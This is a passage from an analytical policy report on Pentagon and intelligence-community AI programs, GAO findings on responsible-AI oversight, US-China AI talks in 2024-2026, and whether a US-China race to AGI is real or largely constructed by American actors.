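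| Contact | Who represented or spoke for the United States | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department officials | Separate summaries, no joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | President Biden | Similar wording on nuclear weapons in both governments' summaries |
| Summit, September 2026 | President Trump | An American announcement of an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
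| Shenzhen, November 2026 | President Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | A Chinese account calling for human control of AI, but nothing on the military agreement Bessent described |

In Geneva, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

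The Lima understanding was more specific. Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define "control" or agree on a way to verify it. Neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision, so both probably gave up little by making the promise.

The origins of the promise to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear launch decisions are good evidence that defense officials do not only promote rivalry. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI proposed seeking this promise from China and Russia, even though it framed AI as a rivalry. The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to the same promise. Diplomats and White House staff negotiated with China years after the commission's proposal.

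The defense and intelligence agencies' part in the 2026 contacts is harder to establish. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the September summit led to the dialogue and the incident channel. Having such a channel implies that an accident could harm both countries, which is close to framing AI as a shared threat. If an incident involved military networks or hacking, the two governments would presumably need their defense and intelligence officials to explain it.

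After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go much further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, and could go further than Directive 3000.09, depending on what "involved" means. But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Pentagon lawyers therefore have no text to compare with the department's rules. Notably, the treasury secretary, not Hegseth, described this agreement about military decisions.

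### What GAO found in October 2026

The Pentagon's domestic work on responsible AI depends on the Responsible AI Division, a small part of the CDAO. On October 14, 2026, GAO published its roughly two-year review of that work. The division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported.

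Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing the review, reports that a 2023 memo had authorized the ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office reorganized under the research and engineering chief. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete, according to the CDAO's records.

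A council that was supposed to coordinate this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was setting up its own oversight and had trouble learning what others had done. The council still had no charter when GAO reported, and GAO thought the council might stop meeting again.

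The council stopped meeting while Biden was still president, so the change of administration cannot fully explain the pause. It resumed meeting in the same month that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg lowered the CDAO's rank.

GAO also asked ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases, officials said none of the project's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI tenets. In three, officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to the same article. The projects included target recognition and a weapon for defeating camouflage, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

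Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps said the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on its classified systems. The Air Force said companies revealed too little about the data and algorithms in their products. Ten projects cannot represent the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February, but the answers show that the written principles had not reached every project.

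GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email.

### The resources behind adoption

Nobody can calculate how many Pentagon staff work on adopting AI for each one who works on using it responsibly, because the department has not fully defined or identified its AI workforce. GAO reported this gap in an earlier review, and as of September 2025 the Pentagon had not reported closing it. The three filled positions work out to one for every 126 reported uses of AI, but this ratio exaggerates the shortage because the services and agencies have their own responsible-AI leads and do much of the work themselves.

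The Pentagon's central responsible-AI program was tiny. The CDAO's responsible-AI line received $9.3 million in fiscal 2025, about 2.5 percent of what the office requested that year for its main research line. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's fiscal 2026 budget was about 24 times the responsible-AI line, even before the Pentagon requested a huge increase for the group. The gap is partly because drones cost more than guidance documents and separate budgets pay for much of the weapons testing.

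Access to senior leaders differs too. Owen West and his deputy, who are setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, report directly to Hegseth, according to Vincent. Their November 30 memo gave them four days to send guidance to the armed forces and one month to consult Congress on purchasing authority. The Responsible AI Division is part of an office that lost direct access to the deputy secretary in 2025.

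### Backers of restraint or promoters of adoption

One reading of this record is that restraint had real supporters in the Pentagon, but they had less influence than the supporters of adoption. Another is that officials wrote the safeguards mainly to make military AI acceptable to troops, companies and the public.

The responsible-AI program fits the second reading better. Its founding plan named faster adoption as a goal, and CDAO officials told GAO that the division's job included "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers" as well as testing and monitoring. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then tied responsible AI to models whose suppliers place no limits on lawful military use. Even GAO argued for responsible AI partly by saying it would help troops adopt the technology quickly. Saying that responsible AI speeds adoption may simply have been the best way to win support in a department that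 wanted speed. But adoption went ahead without the program when reorganization left it short of staff.

Directive 3000.09 fits the first reading better. Its reviews take senior officials' time and can delay a weapon, and they began before the Pentagon had a central AI office or a Chinese AI strategy to respond to. Trump's order to remove barriers is some evidence that people who wanted to move faster found the rules inconvenient, although officials can also complain about rules that cause little delay. A public example of a weapon the reviewers rejected would be much stronger evidence.

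People could support restraint and still be just as worried about China. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean something more ambitious, a credible American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They argue that this promise would benefit the United States by making a preventive war less likely, and note that Cold War leaders sometimes designed their nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. Defense officials can make the same kind of argument for testing weapons or for keeping people in charge of nuclear launches.

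These rules and promises limit how militaries use AI. None of them limits how capable an AI model may become or calls for either country to slow AI development. An official could support all of them and still want the United States to build superintelligence first.

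## What the cases share, and whether the offices shaped the framing

The people who founded American defense and intelligence AI programs between 2017 and 2026 seldom named China in the founding texts. The table compares the main cases. "Granted" covers money that Congress appropriated or the Pentagon moved from other uses, and excludes contract ceilings such as Palantir's.

| Program or office | Founded | Rival in the founding text | First use | Largest known sum granted | Largest known request | Closeness to frontier AI |
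|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | 2017 | None; first task aimed at the Islamic State | Finding objects in drone video | About $70 million to start | Not separately reported | Distant at first; now uses commercial language models |
| Joint AI Center | 2018 | None in its stated goal; China and Russia in that year's AI strategy | Helicopter maintenance | $278.2 million (2021) | $208.8 million (2020, research only) | Distant |
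| ODNI's AI strategy | 2019 | Russia and China | Sorting images, speech and other data | Secret | Secret | Distant at first |
| CDAO | 2022 | None | Merging data and AI offices | More than $340 million for one directorate (2024) | $615.2 million (2024, main research line) | Close since its 2025 contracts with four frontier companies |
| Replicator and its successor, DAWG | 2023 | China | Cheap drones | About $500 million (2023 and 2024) | $54.6 billion (2027) | Distant |
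| NSA AI Security Center | 2023 | China, in its director's remarks | Protecting sensitive AI systems | Secret | Secret | Close; helps protect frontier models from theft |
| Pace-Setting Projects | 2026 | None in the public memo | Drone tactics, AI agents, GenAI.mil | Not separately reported | $0.5 billion (2027) | Close |
| AI computing | 2026 | None in the public request | Planned data centers | None by late November 2026 | $46.0 billion (2027) | Closest |

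Most founders wrote about unnamed adversaries, and officials mentioned China later, in budget requests, testimony and remarks to reporters. Replicator was the clearest exception. The intelligence agencies were also more direct about China, as one would expect, since they study foreign countries.

The programs whose founders stressed China most were not the ones closest to frontier AI. Hicks based her entire case for Replicator on China, but the program bought drones that needed no frontier model. The $46 billion for computing would tie the Pentagon to large models for years, yet officials justified it mainly as a way to stop wasting money on scattered chips. An office can therefore have a large stake in the military rivalry with China and little stake in frontier AI, or the reverse.

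Requests also grew far faster than grants. The largest request in the table is more than a hundred times the largest known grant.

### Two contests under one name

The claim that China is racing in military AI is separate from the claim that it is racing to AGI, and each needs its own evidence. One can show that China is a military competitor by counting its drones and its contracts for targeting software, but to show that it is racing to AGI, one would look for leaders who treat AGI as an urgent goal and concentrate money and computing power on it.

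In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson consider military, economic and superintelligence competition separately and argue that none of them is a "race". They write that military AI has no finish line because each side keeps adding abilities and the other copies them, and that a country could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival. In the economic contest, customers switch easily between models. OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

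Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but they think AI knowledge leaks more easily. They also accept that an AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a lasting one, but doubt it would improve fast enough. This doubt is the weakest part of their case against a race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already do crucial work in AI engineering and may be an early stage of self-improvement.

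Writers on both sides mix the two contests. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth's memo on military AI next to politicians' arguments against regulating AI companies. They insert "between humans and AI" after the memo's word "alignment", although Hegseth may have meant something else. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on Chinese military purchasing documents. Armies need chips, so the documents are relevant to export controls. They would not show that China's leaders are racing to AGI, even though the same controls also slow China's frontier AI companies.

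### Offices that gained from the rivalry

Officials may have promoted the rivalry because it helped their offices. If so, we would expect them to have described AI as a contest with China before politicians and companies did, and to have done so more when their offices' funding or rank was at risk. We would also expect the offices' budgets to have grown afterward.

The timing partly supports the idea that the offices shaped the framing of military AI. Robert Work was planning against Chinese military power years before he founded Maven, and the Pentagon's first AI strategy named China, although President Trump's 2019 order on AI did not. But others also framed AI as a contest with China. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, after China announced its plan to lead the field by 2030. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest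 to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*.

Officials' wording mostly fails the test, since CDAO officials did not talk more about China as the office lost rank. A remark from August 2026 fits better. Emil Michael, who oversees the office, warned that China could overtake the United States in technology and endanger its economic and military superiority, according to RIA Novosti's *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026). By then the Pentagon's $350 billion reconciliation plan, which included money for AI computing, was failing. But this is one remark, relayed by a Russian state news agency that may favor stories about American worries, and Michael had already called China a sophisticated adversary in 2025.

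The budget evidence is also ambiguous. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and the data company Scale AI had lobbied for the increase by pointing to China. It was large for AI but tiny in a defense budget of about $700 billion a year. When officials asked for much more in 2026, senators prioritized munitions.

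Research on threat inflation, the exaggeration of foreign dangers, helps identify who is likely to do it. Rendall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, describe past cases in which the groups responsible had both privileged access to information and a narrow interest in competitive policies. The Air Force had both during the missile-gap debate of the late 1950s. The Pentagon's AI offices clearly have the interest, but they have no privileged information about China's best public models. The intelligence agencies have the information, but how much of their funding depends on AI is secret. Rendall and colleagues apply the comparison mainly to technology companies, which know their own unreleased models better than any official does.

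Hawkish views also have causes other than self-interest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon's 2009 study of psychological biases that favor competitive strategies. An official with nothing to gain might still overestimate a rival, so motives are hard to infer from statements.

Eric Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Jack Shanahan, the Joint AI Center's first director, did much to build these institutions. After leaving office, they wrote opinion articles that, according to CSET, fault the United States for its narrow focus on AGI and praise China for applying AI throughout society.

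### Presidents, legislators and companies

If outsiders set the framing and the offices adopted it, we would expect politicians or executives to have used it first. We would also expect officials to have repeated their phrases and changed emphasis when a new president did, and money to have gone where the outsiders wanted it.

In the earliest known example involving frontier AI, a company brought the idea of an AGI race to American intelligence officials. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told them in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

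Companies also used the argument outside defense. In 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studied a series of congressional hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found what it calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. Altman, a witness, linked American values to light regulation by talking about small businesses. At least one of these hearings was held by a Senate judiciary panel rather than a committee that funds weapons.

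President Biden's team concentrated on China somewhat later. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 came to focus on China. The administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, attributes much of the work behind those controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA and served on Schmidt's commission.

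Matheny's career makes it harder to separate the offices from the people who supposedly influenced them. He had also worked on existential risk at Oxford, so it would be wrong to treat him simply as the agency's representative or as an outsider.

The Trump administration kept the language of a race but defined winning differently and reversed much of Biden's policy. Several of Biden's advisers worried that whoever built AGI first would keep a permanent advantage, so they tried to slow China down. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, wanted the world to run on American technology, which meant selling more of it.

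Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes security experts' anger when Trump let Nvidia resume selling certain AI chips to China. Trump later allowed some sales of a more powerful chip, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. If the security offices had controlled the framing, they would probably have stopped these sales.

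Companies also gained at least as much as the offices. Transformer reports that Palantir won defense contracts worth up to $10 billion while warning about China, and that Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022. The Palantir figure is a maximum, but no AI office in the table has a known grant close to that size.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, gives government a larger role, finding that the framing comes largely from state actors and policy pundits who treat AI as vital to security and to a contest of ideologies. Both accounts can be right if officials mainly spread the idea of a military contest and executives mainly spread the idea of a race to AGI. The Pentagon's role seems to have changed over time. It named China before the White House did in 2019, but by 2026 Hegseth was opening his strategy with the president's order,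 and officials were defending the computing request by citing the president's plan.

### Whether the race to AGI began as a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, makes the best-known case against the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His argument concerns China's aims and does not depend on superintelligence being impossible. In another passage, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he accepts that AI might one day let a leading country keep its advantage indefinitely.

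Writing with Kristy Loke in The Wire China in September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave several reasons:

- Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and think current methods are probably not enough to reach it.
- China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and want AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports.
- There are no signs of a huge state project to build AGI.
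- American companies are racing one another, and use the specter of Chinese AGI to argue for energy, data and lighter regulation.

Transformer adds that China has not gathered its computing power under state control, which a serious national AGI project would need. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Transformer article draws on a research paper its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on that work. These sources are therefore closer to one body of research than to three independent findings.

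Critics reply that Chinese leaders care about AGI more than this suggests. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the government is mobilizing state institutions, elite laboratories and companies together, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. CSET agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but denies that China has played down AGI. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imagined debate, a skeptic says that an earlier Chinese AI "megaproject" cost only $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects. A believer answers that the Communist Party's Politburo stressed developing AGI in spring 2023. Alibaba's chief executive has also called AGI the company's main objective, though companies can want AGI without state direction.

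Part of the disagreement is over how to read AI+, a plan China's government issued in August 2025 to spread AI across the economy. Transformer notes that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, while Jamestown treats the plan's support for frontier models as part of an AGI strategy. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and sounds less dramatic than the English term. When it is translated as "AGI", readers may think an official who wants general-purpose AI in factories is racing to replace human thought.

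Others think there is a race even without a Chinese AGI project. The Hoover Institution's *AI and Global Security* (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a House committee in April 2026 that China was running several AI races, in efficient models, adoption and physical uses such as robots, partly because it lacked chips and capital. According to an article published by the Lowy Institute, Chinese laboratories could follow closely if an American one built superintelligence, and the United States would be unlikely to keep a monopoly.

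The evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on the main point. Chinese interest in AGI is real, but it does not amount to a race, and nobody in this debate has produced evidence of a concentrated state effort. "Almost entirely constructed" is too strong if it means that Americans had no basis for believing in a race. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and American politicians could sincerely misread that goal.

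### China's military AI

A simpler explanation is that the offices talk about China because its military is a serious competitor. If so, warnings should follow Chinese developments and match them in detail, and spending should address particular Chinese strengths.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is buying AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of the PLA's public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 that concerned command, communications, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. The Decoder's summary of their work, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, lists experiments with uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking, drone swarms, deepfake tools and systems that make decisions on their own.

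These are requests, and a military does not always get what it requests. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined contracts the PLA awarded in the same two years and found 2,857 related to AI, won by 1,560 organizations. Only 338 of those organizations won more than one contract. Almost three-quarters of the 338 were firms that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010. State-owned companies and institutes with long military ties are still the leading contractors.

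An earlier CSET study found 343 contracts for AI equipment in a sample of more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020. The two studies counted different things, so we can't calculate a growth rate from them. But the later study found broad, scattered buying, with more than three-quarters of the winners holding a single contract. That looks more like the Pentagon's fifteen separate AI buyers in 2021 than like a secret project to build one decisive system.

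At the end of July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo that the PLA should expand its use of uncrewed technology and "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to Chinese state media reports cited in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). Xi said the test of modernization was the ability to fight.

The PLA has also turned to commercial language models. In November 2026 two House committees reported that the PLA had sought servers able to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, partly for cyber training. They also reported that people linked to a military cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) says the military also wanted AI for medical records and for software development on isolated networks. The details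 deserve some caution, because Republican chairmen wrote the House report to argue for restrictions on Chinese models, and the article is a news agency story edited with AI. The reported uses are much like those of GenAI.mil and the Joint AI Center.

Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defense. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had copied its models' answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. If a military can improve its systems this way, American progress in frontier AI partly benefits the rival it is meant to outpace.

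Public figures for China's military spending do not list AI separately. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* describes a December 2026 estimate by a defense consultancy that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States. Noury (2025), in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, reports that the Pentagon's annual assessment called China's buildup "historic". Both concern ships, missiles and aircraft at least as much as software. They are better evidence for China's advantage in numbers, which was Hicks's reason for Replicator, than for any claim about an AI lead.

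The offices are describing a real contest with China in military AI, and the Pentagon would be negligent to ignore it. The contest explains their spending less well, because Maven grew in wars against other enemies and much of the CDAO's money went to data systems that any large organization needs. None of this evidence shows a race to AGI. An army that installs an existing model on its own servers is adopting AI, and Chan and Ó hÉigeartaigh say adoption is also what China cares about most.

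Some of the competition may also be a reaction to American programs. Arbel and Tokson argue that belief in a race can be self-fulfilling, because each side sees the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the first line of the White House's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. And 1,560 organizations with PLA contracts could form their own constituency, with the same reasons as American contractors to point to a rival. The purchasing records cannot show how much of China's effort would exist without America's.

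### Offices that were ready to receive a new subject

The offices may have mattered even if they never persuaded anyone, because they already existed when politicians began to worry about AGI. If so, we would expect the offices to be older than that worry, and their officials to have said little about AGI until they were given work on it. We would also expect new duties to have gone to these offices by default, and bodies concerned with dangers that countries share to have been few, small or easy to cut.

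The Joint AI Center, Schmidt's commission and the CDAO all existed before ChatGPT. After its release, according to Transformer, members of the Biden administration took up the linked ideas that AGI might come soon, might arrive suddenly and might give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. The heads of the Pentagon's AI offices had said almost nothing about these ideas.

New work then went to security institutions. Congress used a defense authorization act to assign a Pentagon committee the task of forecasting AGI. Because Congress passes that act every year, it is a convenient place for AI provisions, and it naturally assigns work to the Defense Department. Trump later shifted the main instructions on testing AI for national security from the Commerce Department to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

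Government bodies concerned with AI's dangers to everyone were newer and easier to cut. In early 2025 the new Department of Government Efficiency tried to dismiss all federal employees still on probation. Rendall and colleagues report that the government lost most of its staff who worked on AI, including AI safety, as a result. People on probation are usually recent hires, so such a cut does the most damage to the newest work. The CDAO also lost many people that year, but the Pentagon's AI and drone spending did not depend on that one office.

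The funding evidence fits this pattern less well. Congress gave the AGI committee no staff or budget, and the computing request made no progress in 2026. Existing offices had more success gaining duties than gaining funds for frontier AI.

People worried about losing control of AI also had influence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped fund CSET, RAND and a program that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies, according to Transformer, which the foundation also funds. Yet the biggest policy to come from this circle was the restriction on chip exports to China, perhaps partly because the government already had tools for weakening a rival, such as export controls, but few for agreeing on limits with one. The Commerce Department administers those controls, so the Pentagon was not the only institution equipped for a contest with China.

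Another reason is that some people sincerely thought a race would make AI safer. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could pause to solve safety problems. Rendall and colleagues question whether the United States would treat a safety regime as an important goal, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. But anyone who accepted Aschenbrenner's reasoning could come to support competition with China because they feared AI endangered all humanity, without any influence from a defense office.

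When the United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department has no special responsibility for AI accidents, had a leading role on the American side. Earlier that year he had written on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".
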